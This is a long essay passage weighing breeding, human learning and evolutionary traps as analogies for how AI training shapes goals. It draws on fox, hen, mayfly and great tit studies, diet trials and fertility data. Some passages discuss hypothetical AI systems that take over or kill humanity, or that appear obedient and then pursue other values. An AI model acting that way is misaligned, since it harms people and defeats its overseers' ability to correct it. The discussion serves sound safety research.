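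The essay's author doubts that a superintelligent dog would be safe. Such dogs might replace humans with ideal owners, who would love them and play with them more than any person could. While building a world full of happy dogs and these owners, the dogs might ignore humanity, alter it by force or kill it. A dog's affection serves its owner well while humans are the best owners available, but breeding for affection would not have prepared the dog for a choice between humans and something it liked better.

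The author proposes breeding for intelligence and concern for human welfare together, and checking the results often. This should be easier with language models than with dogs, because gradient descent is more precise than breeding and a language model can represent a complex idea such as human welfare. The author grants that a model may still not adopt that idea as a goal, and concludes that no analogy can replace studying trained systems.

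### MIRI's response

Neither Yudkowsky nor Soares appears to have answered the breeding argument directly, although Yudkowsky called Christiano's post as a whole a solid contribution. A critic who raised the argument after their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, came out found no reply to it in the online material for the relevant chapter.

*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, another of the book's online supplements, comes closest to an answer. In it, Yudkowsky and Soares write that humans play the part of natural selection in AI development, not the part of an engineer who designs a machine from first principles. They say that developers force AI systems to "stumble blindly around" until the systems find structures that produce the desired behaviour, and that the developers don't know what those structures are.

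This is a good reply to someone who compares developers with engineers, but it works less well against Christiano. Breeders don't know how an animal's genes produce a gentle temperament either. Unlike natural selection, they choose what to select for and can change their choice when they dislike the result.

A MIRI staff member answered the critic, but stressed that neither Yudkowsky nor Soares had seen the reply. He pointed out that tigers are bright orange. Their prey cannot easily tell orange from green, so selection for hiding from prey left tigers easy for humans to see. Similarly, he argued, developers will shape AI systems only in ways they know how to test. Breeders also start with an animal whose main traits they already know, and each generation differs only slightly from the last. He thinks AI systems are far less constrained. Even with dogs, he added, people who bred for bulldogs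 and pugs also got breathing problems.

The critic replied that developers can specify billions of examples of the behaviour they want, while nobody could breed a dog to speak English. He also argued that training tends to find simple patterns that fit the examples, so counting all the strange systems that would pass the same tests exaggerates the danger. Another MIRI employee answered that the simplest pattern in the data might still be unsafe. The critic did not dispute this. He expects the risk to grow once AI systems train other AI systems on material that people cannot check in time.

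A reviewer of the book listed further powers that developers have and evolution lacks, such as testing a system in situations chosen to expose its faults and partly examining its internal workings. A defender of the book replied that these powers belong to the whole research effort and do not make the result of any single training run predictable. That is true, but a breeder cannot predict a particular puppy's temperament either, and breeding still works when the breeder can recognise a bad result before it does lasting harm. The comparison therefore depends on whether AI developers can also recognise bad results that early.

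### Foxes bred for tameness

Breeders use a simple equation to predict how a trait will respond to selection:

*R* = *h*² × *S*,

where *S* is the difference between the chosen parents' average and the population's average, *h*² is the share of the variation that offspring inherit, and *R* is the change in the next generation's average. Suppose the animals in a population average 3 on a scale of tameness. If the breeder chooses parents that average 6, and *h*² is 0.3, the next generation should average 3.9. The equation covers only the trait that the breeder measures. Other traits may change too if the same genes affect them.

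In 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began the best-known experiment of this kind, breeding silver foxes for tameness in Siberia. He started with 30 males and 100 females from fur farms. Every month, an experimenter offered each pup food while trying to stroke and handle it. When the foxes matured, the researchers graded them, from those that fled or bit to an "elite" group that whimpered for attention and licked people's hands. They bred only about 5% of the males and 20% of the females.

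Lyudmila Trut, who ran the experiment after Belyaev, reported in 1999 that 18% of pups were elite in the tenth generation, 35% in the twentieth, and 70% to 80% after 30 to 35 generations. The team had limited the pups' contact with people so that tameness would reflect inheritance more than experience. They also bred a separate line for aggression, and the animals in that line became more hostile to people.

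Trut also reported changes in traits that nobody had selected for. A white patch on the head appeared in 12.4% of the tame foxes, compared with 0.7% of ordinary farm foxes. Curled tails appeared in 9.4% of the tame foxes, compared with 0.8% of the ordinary ones. Many biologists took this as evidence that selecting for tameness alone produces a set of features common in domestic animals.

Kathryn Lord and colleagues challenged that interpretation in 2020. They traced the foxes to fur farms in eastern Canada, where people had been breeding foxes since the late nineteenth century. Friendly foxes and white-spotted coats had appeared there decades before Belyaev began. Some of the unusual features may have come with the original animals and become more common by chance in a small breeding population. Trut and her colleagues replied that the behaviour of their tame foxes goes well beyond anything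 recorded on the Canadian farms.

There is still good evidence that selection made the foxes tamer, because the tame and aggressive lines came from similar farm stock and diverged under opposite selection. But the criticism does weaken the foxes as an example of unmeasured traits changing along with a measured one, which is the danger the MIRI staff member described. The foxes also lived on a farm and met people under controlled conditions, so nobody tested whether they would stay friendly if they gained anything like the new powers that Christiano's breeders would have to worry about.

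### Hens and the choice of what to measure

In 1982, William Muir of Purdue University began breeding hens to live in shared cages, where hens often peck one another to death. Egg producers usually limited the damage by trimming the birds' beaks, but Muir left the beaks intact. He housed sisters and half-sisters together and selected whole families by how well the group survived and laid eggs, instead of picking the best individual layers.

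Yearly mortality in the shared cages fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the fourth, about the same as the 9.1% among unselected hens that lived alone and had no cage-mates to attack them. Eggs per hen placed in the cages rose from 91 to 237, mostly because the hens lived longer.

Muir and his colleague James Craig also compared the new line with a commercial line that breeders had selected for individual egg production. In cages of twelve, about 89% of the commercial hens died, compared with 54% of unselected hens and 20% of hens from Muir's line. The commercial hens had a different ancestry, so the selection method may not explain the whole difference.

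An example with invented numbers shows why the choice of measure can have such a large effect. Suppose a hen in a cage of nine bullies the others, which lets her lay 20 more eggs a year but makes each of the other eight lay 5 fewer. She looks like the best layer, although the cage as a whole loses 20 eggs a year. Breeders will keep her daughters if they rank individual hens, but reject the family if they rank cages.

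Muir's hens were related, which probably helped as well. Under Hamilton's rule, a hen that harms her sister makes copies of her own genes less likely to be passed on, and selecting whole families made this effect part of the breeding programme.

The hens support both sides of the argument about AI. Breeders who selected hens by their individual egg counts got hens that laid well but pecked one another to death, so deliberate selection can produce a dangerous trait that nobody wanted. But people could see the dead hens, and selecting on a different measure nearly eliminated the problem within a few generations. If Muir had kept his hens in single cages, the aggression would have appeared only when a farmer put them together.

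### Dogs without owners

Most of the world's dogs roam freely and choose their own mates, so they show what happens to domesticated animals when no one controls their breeding. Many live on streets and rubbish dumps and depend on people for food. In an Indian study published in 2016, Manabi Paul and colleagues followed 364 free-ranging pups from 95 litters. Only 19% survived to breeding age, and people had a part in 63% of the deaths, for example by hitting pups with vehicles or removing them.

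Despite these dangers, free-ranging dogs keep some of the social abilities of pets. In a 2020 experiment with 160 of them in Indian cities, Debottam Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a stranger point to one of two covered bowls. About half the dogs would not approach, but about 80% of those that did went to the bowl the stranger had pointed to.

Australia's dingoes, which descend from dogs that people brought to the continent at least 3,000 years ago, have lived apart from breeders for much longer. They are generally wary of people, hunt for themselves and kill sheep, although pups can become tame if people raise them. Natural selection and a wild upbringing may both have contributed to the change.

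Free-ranging dogs suggest that bred behaviour can persist without supervision, while dingoes suggest that it can erode when animals no longer depend on people. Neither group shows what dogs would do if they had great power over humans. A defender of the evolution analogy, making a point like Yudkowsky's, objects to the breeding comparison because developers cannot test how an AI system will behave once it has such power. They could give the system power gradually or try to convince it that it had already taken control. The defender expects both methods to fail, because small tests leave out the decisive situation and a capable system would not believe the deception. This limits what the success of breeders can show, though developers might still learn something from the smaller tests.

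An article on the website Human Progress applies the distinction between domestic and feral animals to AI. It argues that AI systems are still being domesticated, because designers, consumers and regulators decide which ones survive and mostly want friendly, cooperative systems. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophy paper by Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, argues that the type of selection matters because natural selection is ruthlessly competitive and favours cooperation only under particular conditions. Intelligent aliens that evolved would therefore plausibly share human selfishness and hunger for power. An AI system need not have that history. But people who select AI systems for appearing friendly may not notice what other traits they are selecting. Egg producers made this mistake when they looked only at egg counts.

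### A person's learning as the comparison

Breeding and natural selection both act on genomes, but gradient descent changes the network that performs the task, which resembles within-lifetime learning. Steven Byrnes argues for this kind of comparison in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. He warns against extending the parallel between evolution and gradient descent to AGI. People are tempted to draw that parallel because reinforcement learning also has two layers.

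In the comparison with human learning, the brain's reward system corresponds to the training signal, and a person's adult values correspond to the trained AI system's goals. Quintin Pope objects that the evolution analogy confuses the two levels. In 2022, he roughly weighted the evidence about how training relates to goals, giving about 60% to human learning, 4% to human evolution, and the other 36% to sources such as economics and machine learning. He later moved much of the weight to results from machine learning.

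Pope points out that humans evolved only once, whereas billions of people have each learned their values from a somewhat different life. Researchers can also watch people learn and run experiments on them. People are not independent trials, however, because nearly all of them have similar reward circuits. Pope accepts that humans are a tiny sample of possible minds, but argues that evolution provides an even narrower sample.

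If this comparison holds, an agent in new surroundings will keep pursuing what it learned to value, even when something else would bring more reward. Pope expects most people would refuse to press a button that stimulated their brain's reward system as strongly as possible but killed someone they love. Their values came from past rewards, but they do not value reward itself above everything else. He also thinks someone who loves dogs would be very unlikely to wipe them out after gaining great power, although he expects some people would harm themselves by recklessly altering their own minds.

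The prediction is more hopeful than the one from natural selection because it suggests that an AI system's goals will be recognisably connected to what its training rewarded. It does not imply that the system will be obedient, however. Goals that resist change in one situation can change when new rewards act directly on the learning process. For example, most people avoid heroin because of other things they value, but some who try it come to value the drug above their families.

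Supporters of the learning comparison also point out how reliably people come to care about others. People who are blind from birth never receive rewards that depend on sight, yet they do not seem to care less about other people. Physicists still love their families after learning to describe them as collections of particles. The genome can therefore produce some of the same values in people with very different experiences.

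One critic replied that AI developers have a harder task, because they have to aim the learning process at a goal they choose. The genome reliably makes people care about family, food and friends, but this does not show that anyone could make people care about a different target instead. The regularity of human values is therefore weak evidence that developers can give an AI the goal they intend.

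The greatest weakness of the comparison with human learning is that nobody chooses what the brain rewards. As the January 2026 essay points out, lying, cheating, humiliating people and hurting them can all feel good. Parents and teachers can praise or punish a child, but they cannot stop cruelty from being enjoyable in itself. AI developers have more control than parents because they can decide what to reward, but a badly chosen reward can do more damage because it may shape the whole system.

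An AI system can depart from its developers' intentions in two ways. The system may value something other than the reward, and the reward may differ from what the developers wanted. Human learning provides evidence about the first problem but little about the second, because the evolved reward system does not express any living person's intentions. Upbringing is a closer comparison for the second, since parents do have intentions. The MIRI staff member used upbringing as a warning, because some children learn to appear obedient and follow quite different values once they leave home.

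Animal breeding and human learning each match only part of AI training. In AI training, developers set the criterion, gradient descent adjusts the network directly, and developers can retrain a system when they notice faults in it.

| | Natural selection | Animal breeding | Human learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the criterion? | Nobody. It follows from which organisms reproduce. | The breeder, who may choose a poor measure. | Nobody chooses the brain's reward triggers, though parents and society add rewards of their own. |
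| What does the process adjust? | Genomes, which then build brains that learn. | Genomes, through the choice of parents. | The brain itself, throughout life. |
| Can anyone correct failures? | No. Selection responds only through later reproduction, without foresight. | Yes, over generations, if the breeder notices the failure and still controls which animals mate. | Partly. Other people can teach or punish, but cannot redesign the reward system. |
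| What does it predict for AI in new conditions? | A capable system may pursue goals that no longer serve the training signal. | Selected behaviour will probably hold under conditions like those developers tested, but may fail far beyond them or in ways nobody measured. | The system will keep goals related to what training rewarded, even where they no longer earn the most reward. |

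## How animals and human appetites respond to changed environments

Both sides of the debate accept that an evolved response can fail in new surroundings, but they disagree about how often this happens and how much harm it does. Field studies of animals and feeding trials with people provide evidence on both questions.

### Evolutionary traps

Evolved behaviour depends on cues, such as a smell, colour or temperature, that accompanied good results in the ancestral environment. When people suddenly change an animal's surroundings, something harmful may start to produce the cue. *Ecological and evolutionary traps* (Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman, 2002) calls this an evolutionary trap if animals that follow the cue survive or reproduce less well. National Geographic (2013) gives the example of Cuban tree frogs, which try to eat Christmas lights because they evolved to attack glowing things long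 before electric bulbs existed.

Bruce Robertson, Jennifer Rehage and Andrew Sih set two conditions for a trap in their 2013 review, *Ecological novelty and the emergence of evolutionary traps*. An animal must prefer one option to another that is available, or find it at least as attractive, and it must do worse by choosing it. A bird that nests in a poor wood because rivals have filled the good one is therefore not in a trap. A trap can arise because a harmful option gives off a stronger cue, because a familiar option becomes harmful without looking any different, or through both changes at once. For example, a hayfield still looks like a good place to nest after farmers start mowing it before the chicks can fly.

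The speed of the change also matters, because selection can adjust a response if it has enough generations. Robertson and Blumstein (2019) therefore treat traps as a result of rapid ecological change.

### Beetles on bottles, mayflies on roads

In September 1981, two entomologists in Western Australia saw male jewel beetles trying to mate with a discarded beer bottle. The males fly a metre or two above the ground in search of the females, which are large and cannot fly, according to Australian Geographic's *Australia's beer-loving jewel beetle*. *Beetles on the Bottle* (Gwynne and Rentz, 1983) reports that when the entomologists set out four bottles, two attracted beetles within 30 minutes. The entomologists counted six males in all, and none left its bottle unless dislodged. Ants attacked one of the males while it clung to the glass.

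Gwynne and Rentz suggested that the male beetles were responding to the bottles' colour and to the small bumps on the glass, which reflect light much as a female's pitted wing covers do. Males could not have evolved to reject bottles before bottles existed. But the evidence is thin, because it comes from a handful of beetles and nobody compared the offspring of males that met bottles with those of males that did not. Scientific American's *The beetle and the beer bottle* noted that nobody had studied whether the bottles harmed the beetle population.

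The evidence on mayflies is much stronger because researchers identified the cue by experiment. Light reflected from a smooth, flat surface such as water is horizontally polarised, meaning it vibrates mostly in a horizontal direction, and many water insects use it to find water. Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics (1998), in *Why Do Mayflies Lay Their Eggs En Masse on Dry Asphalt Roads?*, studied six species that hatch from a mountain creek near Budapest and often mate and lay eggs on the road beside it.

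The team laid sheets of different materials on the road and counted the mayflies that landed on a 10-centimetre square of each in 30 seconds. The table gives the totals from 24 such counts of one species on one evening in May 1997, with the team's measurements of the light each material reflected.

| Surface | Brightness (foil = 100) | Degree of polarisation | Landings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shiny black plastic | 23 | 55% | 651 |
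| Matt black cloth | 24 | 9% | 29 |
| Shiny aluminium foil | 100 | 3% | 12 |
| Matt white cloth | 100 | 3% | 2 |

The black cloth was about as dark as the black plastic, and the bright foil attracted hardly any mayflies, so neither darkness nor brightness explains the difference. The swarm followed the plastic when the team carried it slowly along, keeping it flat. When they held it upright, its reflections were no longer horizontally polarised and the mayflies did not swarm over it.

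Dry asphalt polarised about 31% of the light it reflected, and wet asphalt about 51%. Ripples made the direction of polarisation vary across the creek, while it was nearly uniform across the road. The road was also warmer, which kept the mayflies active for about 15 minutes longer in the evening. Egri, Pereszlényi and colleagues (2017), in *How can Asphalt Roads Extend the Range of In Situ Polarized Light*, add that females of one species fly upstream after mating, and that a bridge with an asphalt surface can divert them along the road.

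Each female carries 6,000 to 9,000 eggs, and all the eggs she lays on a road die. This satisfies both of Robertson, Rehage and Sih's conditions. But Kriska and colleagues did not measure what share of the population's eggs ended up on asphalt, so their study doesn't show how much the mistake harms the species.

The mayflies flew, courted and laid eggs over the road as they did over the creek, much like the robot that crosses the room competently but stops at the door instead of the tool. The comparison is limited because a mayfly has a few fixed responses, while the warning argument is mainly about systems that plan.

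Some animals can learn to escape an evolutionary trap. According to *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps*, a 2019 review, animals often respond to a new situation at first as they did to old ones. To do better the next time, an animal has to survive the mistake and notice the bad result. An adult mayfly can't learn this way because it lives only briefly and never finds out what happened to its eggs.

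### One species, two outcomes

Great tits are woodland songbirds that feed their chicks largely on caterpillars, which are plentiful for only a short time each spring. Caterpillar numbers peak earlier when the weather is warm. The chicks need the most food about 33 days after their mother lays her first egg, so she has to start laying about a month before the peak, using early spring cues to predict when it will come.

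Great tits in Wytham Woods, near Oxford, have adjusted well to warmer springs. Charmantier, McCleery and colleagues (2008), in *Adaptive Phenotypic Plasticity in Response to Climate Change*, analysed records from 1961 to 2007, a period that included the two warmest early springs in 349 years of English temperature records. The average laying date became about 14 days earlier. The caterpillars the birds eat also appeared earlier, so the interval between laying and the caterpillars' appearance did not change, and the bird population grew.

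Females that bred in several years laid earlier in the warmer ones. They adjusted by as much as the whole population did, so the birds did not need to evolve to lay earlier. Biologists call such flexibility within one lifetime phenotypic plasticity.

Evolution is unlikely to explain the shift to earlier laying dates. The shift was about two standard deviations in 47 years, or roughly 23.5 generations, which is 0.085 standard deviations per generation. Only about 16% of the variation in laying date is heritable, so by the breeder's equation, selection would have needed parents that laid 0.085/0.16 = 0.53 standard deviations earlier than average in every generation. Charmantier and colleagues found that actual selection was at most a quarter that strong.

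In *Warmer springs lead to mistimed reproduction in great tits*, Visser, van Noordwijk and colleagues (1998) found that great tits in the Hoge Veluwe, a Dutch national park, did not lay their eggs any earlier over 23 years, although selection for early laying grew stronger. They attributed this to a difference in how climate change had affected the conditions in which the birds decide when to lay and the conditions that determine how well that timing works.

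*Recent natural variability in global warming weakened phenological mismatch and selection* (Visser, Lindner and colleagues, 2021) reports that Dutch laying dates follow the average temperature from 11 March to 20 April, while the caterpillar peak follows the temperature from 6 March to 14 May. During the early decades of the study, the caterpillars' period warmed faster than the birds'. The caterpillar peak also moves about 6 days earlier per degree of warming, compared with 3.3 days for laying, so one degree of warming in both periods advances the caterpillars by nearly three days more than the birds. At Wytham, by contrast, birds and caterpillars responded to early-spring warmth at almost the same rate.

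*Contrasting Patterns of Phenotypic Plasticity in Reproductive Traits* (2010) found that the Dutch and British birds respond to temperature similarly on average. The same behaviour can therefore succeed in one wood and fall short in another, depending on how well early spring predicts the food supply there.

*Variable responses to large-scale climate change in European Parus populations* compared 24 populations of tits in six countries and found that temperature changes before and after laying could not fully explain the differences between them. Whether the birds raise a second brood in the same season also seems to matter, because it changes the best time to start the first.

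Researchers also disagree about which cues the birds use. The University of Oxford reported that the best predictor of a female's laying date at Wytham was when oaks within 50 metres of her nest came into leaf. But *Spring phenology does not affect timing* describes an aviary experiment in which pairs given leafing birch branches and caterpillars did not lay earlier.

Wytham is not a reliable guide to Britain as a whole. According to BirdGuides' *Are caterpillars and caterpillar-eating birds out of sync?*, a nationwide study found that when the caterpillar peak comes 10 days earlier, great tits lay only 5.3 days earlier.

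Breeding out of step with the caterpillar supply has so far harmed individual Dutch birds more than their population. *Phenological mismatch strongly affects individual fitness but not population demography* analysed 37 years of Hoge Veluwe data and found that late breeders raised fewer young that survived to breed, but that the mismatch did not noticeably affect population growth. *Early birds of the future*, an article from NIOO-KNAW, the Dutch institute that runs the study, explains why. Eight or nine out of ten chicks normally die in their first year. If three die early because caterpillars are scarce, the other seven face less competition and are more likely to survive. The institute warns that this compensation has a limit.

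Evolution is unlikely to close the gap soon. The same team bred great tits in aviaries for early laying and placed their eggs in wild nests. When the young grew up, they did not lay significantly earlier than wild birds.

### How common is falling behind?

In *Adaptive responses of animals to climate change are most likely insufficient* (2019), Viktoriia Radchuk and colleagues looked for a general pattern. They screened 10,090 abstracts and found 71 studies with suitable data, most of them on birds. Each study had to record the change in climate, the change in a trait such as breeding date, and whether selection favoured the change in the trait.

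Birds generally shifted events such as breeding earlier as temperatures rose, and this clearly helped some species. But selection still tended to favour the earliest individuals, which means the average bird had not shifted its timing far enough. According to a mathematical model, this lag might already threaten some species.

In the typical case, the old response still pushes behaviour in the right direction but not far enough, so the result falls between the mayfly's trap and Wytham's success. The data lean heavily towards common, well-studied birds, so we can't use them to estimate how often evolved behaviour fails in general.

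The lag can shrink as well as grow. Visser and colleagues found that the Dutch mismatch peaked around 1998 and then shrank, because late-spring warming slowed while the birds continued to lay earlier. They expect it to grow again, to between 7 and 15 days by late this century, depending on greenhouse gas emissions.

### Sweetness, energy and appetite

Writers on both sides of the AI debate cite the human taste for sugar, which once led people to scarce high-energy food and now leads them to sweets. Trials suggest that sweetness explains only a small part of overeating, although this history makes overeating look like an evolutionary trap.

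The best-known trial is *Ultra-Processed Diets Cause Excess Calorie Intake and Weight Gain* (2019), by Kevin Hall and colleagues at the US National Institutes of Health. Ultra-processed foods are industrial products such as packaged snacks, soft drinks and ready meals. Twenty adults lived in a hospital ward for four weeks. They spent two weeks on an ultra-processed diet and two on an unprocessed one, in random order, and ate as much as they liked. The researchers matched the meals offered on the two diets for calories, sugar, fat, fibre and protein.

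Volunteers ate about 500 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet than on the unprocessed diet. They gained 0.9 kilograms on the ultra-processed diet and lost the same amount on the unprocessed one. Both diets offered the same amount of sugar, and the volunteers rated them equally pleasant, so sugar and enjoyment don't readily explain the result.

People may also have eaten more on the ultra-processed diet because they ate those meals faster and because the solid food in them had more calories per gram. The extra calories came entirely from carbohydrate and fat, while protein intake hardly changed. This fits a theory that people eat until they have had enough protein, though Hall and colleagues thought this could explain at most half of the increase.

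Later trials found effects of very different sizes. In 2024, Shoko Hamano and colleagues in Japan reported that nine overweight men ate about 810 more calories a day, and chewed less, during a week of ultra-processed food than during a week of minimally processed food. In 2025, Samuel Dicken and colleagues published a trial in which 55 English adults followed each kind of diet for eight weeks at home. Both diets met official British advice on healthy eating. People lost about 2% of their weight on the minimally processed diet and about 1% on the ultra-processed one. The effect of processing was much smaller than in Hall's trial.

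The Sweet Tooth trial, which researchers in the Netherlands and Britain reported in 2025, also tested the effect of sweetness directly. For six months, 180 adults ate diets with many, some or few sweet-tasting foods. No differences developed between the groups in liking for sweetness, energy intake or body weight.

These results suggest that people may overeat mainly because their cues for stopping fail, while their desire for sweetness still works much as it used to. People stop eating in response to signals such as the bulk of a meal, the time it takes to eat and perhaps its protein. Those signals roughly track energy in unprocessed food, but food that is soft, dense and quick to eat delivers more energy before they take effect. The trials are too short and too small to settle the matter, and researchers still dispute whether "ultra-processed" is a useful category or a rough label for several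 distinct properties.

A second common explanation of obesity is that modern people burn too little energy because they sit too much. Amanda McGrosky, Amy Luke, Herman Pontzer and colleagues tested this in *Energy expenditure and obesity across the economic spectrum* (2025), using measurements from 4,213 adults in 34 populations, from hunter-gatherers to office workers. The volunteers drank water containing harmless rare isotopes, and the rate at which these left the body showed how much energy each person used.

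People in richer countries were heavier and fatter, but they burned more energy in total because larger bodies need more. After adjusting for body size, energy use was about 6% to 11% lower in the most developed populations. This difference accounted for only about one-tenth of the extra body fat that came with economic development. By elimination, most of the rest has to come from eating more. In the 25 populations with data on diet, those that ate a larger share of ultra-processed food had more body fat.

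That last finding is a correlation between populations, which differ in many other ways, and the team inferred food intake from energy use instead of measuring it. Still, the shift from foraging to office work seems to explain little of the increase in obesity, even though it is a plausible example of mismatch. A large, recent change in the environment is not necessarily the one that caused the harm.

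The response also varies from person to person. Nearly all American adults can buy the same food, but only about 40% have obesity. Obesity also harms health more clearly than it harms evolutionary fitness. It can reduce fertility, but many of the deaths it causes come after people have had their children.

### Failures attract attention

Surprising failures attract more attention than behaviours that still work, so these cases are not a random sample of evolved behaviours. Gwynne and Rentz won an Ig Nobel Prize, an award for research that makes people laugh and then think, for reporting that male beetles try to mate with beer bottles. Suppose people change the surroundings of 1,000 evolved responses, and 50 fail badly. If biologists write up 20 of the failures and 10 of the 950 responses that still work, two-thirds of the published cases will be failures, although only 5% of the responses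 failed.

Great tits evolved to nest in tree holes, but both long-term studies rely on wooden boxes with a hole in the front, which no ancestral tit ever saw. The birds treat the boxes as tree holes and raise their young in them successfully. The boxes set off an old response, just as the asphalt did, but because the result is good, nobody calls them a trap.

Some animals reported to prefer bad habitats may not actually prefer them. Robertson warned in *A framework for understanding ecological traps and an evaluation of existing evidence* that much of the literature "may be weak at best" as evidence of such preferences. Many studies show that animals do poorly in a place without showing that they preferred it.

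There is also an opposite bias, toward species that coped. A species that responded disastrously may have vanished before anyone studied it, and long-term projects usually choose common animals that are easy to find every year. We don't know which bias is larger. Studies like those at Wytham and the Hoge Veluwe are valuable partly because the researchers chose the population before they knew how it would respond, and kept counting regardless of the result.

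### Which failures can be predicted?

Once researchers know which cue an animal follows, they can often predict when it will mislead the animal. Mayflies look for horizontally polarised light, so researchers could have expected other smooth, dark surfaces to mislead them. Gábor Horváth and colleagues tested solar panels and reported in 2010 that they attracted mayflies and other water insects. Knowing the cue also helps researchers find a remedy. Dividing the panels with white lines, which polarise light only weakly, made them 10 to 26 times less attractive to the insects.

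The great tits provided a stricter test. In 1998, the increasing mismatch could have been a coincidence, because several things were changing over the same years. The mismatch then shrank when late-spring warming slowed, as the explanation based on two temperature periods implied it should.

Both predictions depended on years of work to find the cue each animal responds to. Before that work, an observer would have known only that mayflies lay eggs on water and that tits breed in spring. Earlier biologists thought that mayflies used roads as landmarks for swarming, or that wet asphalt looked shiny to them. Neither idea explains why mayflies lay eggs on dry roads. In the case of human diet, sweetness and lack of exercise seemed the obvious causes, but neither now looks like the main one.

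The extent of the damage is harder to predict than its direction. It depends on whether the animal can learn, whether better options remain nearby, and whether the survivors benefit when others die. Even at the Hoge Veluwe, with 48 years of records, Visser and colleagues found that the same degree of mismatch now produces weaker selection than it once did. They tested five possible explanations, and none accounted for the change.

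## Whether human reproduction has come apart from fitness

Both sides of the AI debate cite human reproduction more than any other case. Jacob Cannell points to the billions of people alive as proof of evolutionary success, while those who treat evolution as a warning point to how few children many people have. Both figures are accurate. Population size mostly reflects births and deaths over the past century, while the birth rate is a better guide to population size in the next century.

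### More people, fewer births

Roughly 5 million people were alive when farming began some 12,000 years ago, although estimates run from 1 million to 10 million. The UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) gives 8.2 billion for 2024, about 1,600 times as many. But fertility has fallen. Demographers measure it as the number of children a woman would have if she lived through her childbearing years at current birth rates. According to UN estimates reported by Università Cattolica (2025), it was about 5 in the 1960s and will be about 1.8 by 2100.

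| Date | World population | Births per woman |
|---|---|---|
| Start of farming | about 5 million | not known |
| Mid-1960s | 3.3 billion | about 5 |
| 1990 | 5.3 billion | 3.31 |
| 2024 | 8.2 billion | 2.25 |
| 2100 (UN projection) | 10.2 billion | 1.8 |

In the long run, a population needs about 2.1 births per woman to replace itself. The figure is above 2 because women have slightly more boys than girls, and some girls die before they can have children. In 2024, 68% of the world's people lived in countries below that level, according to N-IUSSP's *Did you know?*.

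Population could grow while fertility fell because death rates had fallen too. In most past societies, about half of all children died before adulthood, but more than 95% now reach age five. Growth also continues for decades after fertility drops, because the many children born earlier grow up and have children themselves. The UN Population Division attributes 79% of the increase it expects by 2054 to this effect. It projects that the population will peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

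That projection may be too high. China's population was already 9.6 million below the UN's 2024 projection. In the UN's low-birth scenario, world population peaks at 8.9 billion in 2053 and falls to 7.0 billion by 2100. The 2024 edition was still the UN Population Division's main report in October 2026, although Wood Mackenzie's *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand* (2026) had forecast a new one for July.

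*Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (Aris, 2026) describes a paper by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, who expect world population to peak in 2056. They estimate that world fertility in 2026 is 2.19, while the replacement level is about 2.2. That level is higher than the 2.1 usual in rich countries because more children die in poor countries. Many countries don't record births well enough to measure such a small gap, and the economists say only that fertility is probably below replacement.

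Cannell's standard for failure is extinction, and none of these projections comes close to it. But they mean that the past growth he relies on is unlikely to continue for long. Low fertility alone doesn't show that people have stopped acting in ways that promote their fitness, because people who have fewer children sometimes end up with more descendants.

### Do smaller families leave more descendants?

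A "Darwinian demon", an animal that breeds as fast as its body allows, would usually do badly because it could not look after all its young (Mace, *When not to have another baby*). A couple with two children who each have three children end up with six grandchildren, while a couple with four children who each have one end up with four. If parents in rich countries are like the first couple, low fertility could increase their fitness.

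Evolutionary biologists took up the question after Daniel Vining challenged them in 1986 by observing that high-status families in modern societies did not use their extra resources to have more children (Liu and Lummaa, 2013). Rosemary Hopcroft found an exception in 2006. In a representative sample of Americans, men with higher incomes had more biological children, although women with higher incomes had fewer. But fertility has fallen as whole societies have grown richer, and Lam (2003), in *Evolutionary Biology and Rational Choice in Models of Fertility*, considers this perhaps the hardest fact for any theory of human fertility to explain.

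The best evidence that having fewer children can lead to more descendants comes from historical Quebec. Oded Galor and Marc Klemp (2019) used a genealogy of nearly half a million people who lived there from 1608 to 1800. Couples at the time made little attempt to delay a first child, so Galor and Klemp used the time between marriage and first birth to estimate how easily each couple conceived. Couples who conceived fastest had the most children, but after several generations, those who conceived at a moderate pace had the most descendants, apparently because their children were more likely to marry and to learn to read.

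This is a clear case of the trade-off, but "moderate" in colonial Quebec still meant a very large family by today's standards. The result shows that the best number of children was below the maximum, but not that it was anywhere near two.

In a study published in 1995, Hillard Kaplan and colleagues tested the idea by interviewing 7,107 men in Albuquerque, New Mexico, about their families. Men from larger families got less education and earned less, so each additional child seemed to disadvantage its siblings. But any effect on the siblings' own reproduction was too small to matter, and the men with the most children also had the most grandchildren.

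Counting grandchildren might miss a benefit that takes longer to appear. Anna Goodman, Ilona Koupil and David Lawson (2012) therefore followed the descendants of 14,000 Swedes born between 1915 and 1929. Children from small families did better at school and earned more, and the advantage lasted for up to four generations. It was greatest in families that were already well off. But small families had fewer descendants in the long run, according to the Royal Society's *Small family size increases the wealth of descendants but reduces evolutionary success* (2012).

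Jason Collins explains in *Socioeconomic status versus fitness* why greater wealth alone is not enough to support the hypothesis that investing in fewer children increases fitness. The investment must eventually produce extra descendants, and in Sweden it had not done so after four generations.

James Boone and Karen Kessler proposed in 1999 that high-status families who have fewer children might still end up with more descendants over centuries, because they survive rare famines and epidemics much better than others, much as the plant that keeps some seeds dormant survives a drought. The Swedish families lived through a peaceful century with no famine, so their records can't be used to test this. But the survival benefit would have to be large. If having fewer children halves a family's descendants in ordinary times, its members would have to survive the next disaster at twice the rate of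 everyone else to make up the difference.

Kaplan's group interpreted the Albuquerque results differently. In the past, they argued, further investment in a child soon achieved little, so it made sense for parents to have another. In a modern economy, each extra year of education can keep raising a child's earnings, and parents who respond to this keep investing in the children they have. Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues (2002) concluded that modern people have fewer children, and produce and consume more wealth, than would maximise fitness.

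On this account, parents are skilfully doing what used to help people leave descendants, which is raising successful children, even as the number of descendants falls. This resembles goal misgeneralisation more closely than contraception does, because parents plan for years to reach a goal that used to track fitness. The explanation is plausible, but the Albuquerque and Swedish studies mainly establish the gap between success and number of descendants, not the parents' motives. Parents of small families also differ from other parents in many ways that the researchers could not fully measure.

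### Did foragers make the same choice?

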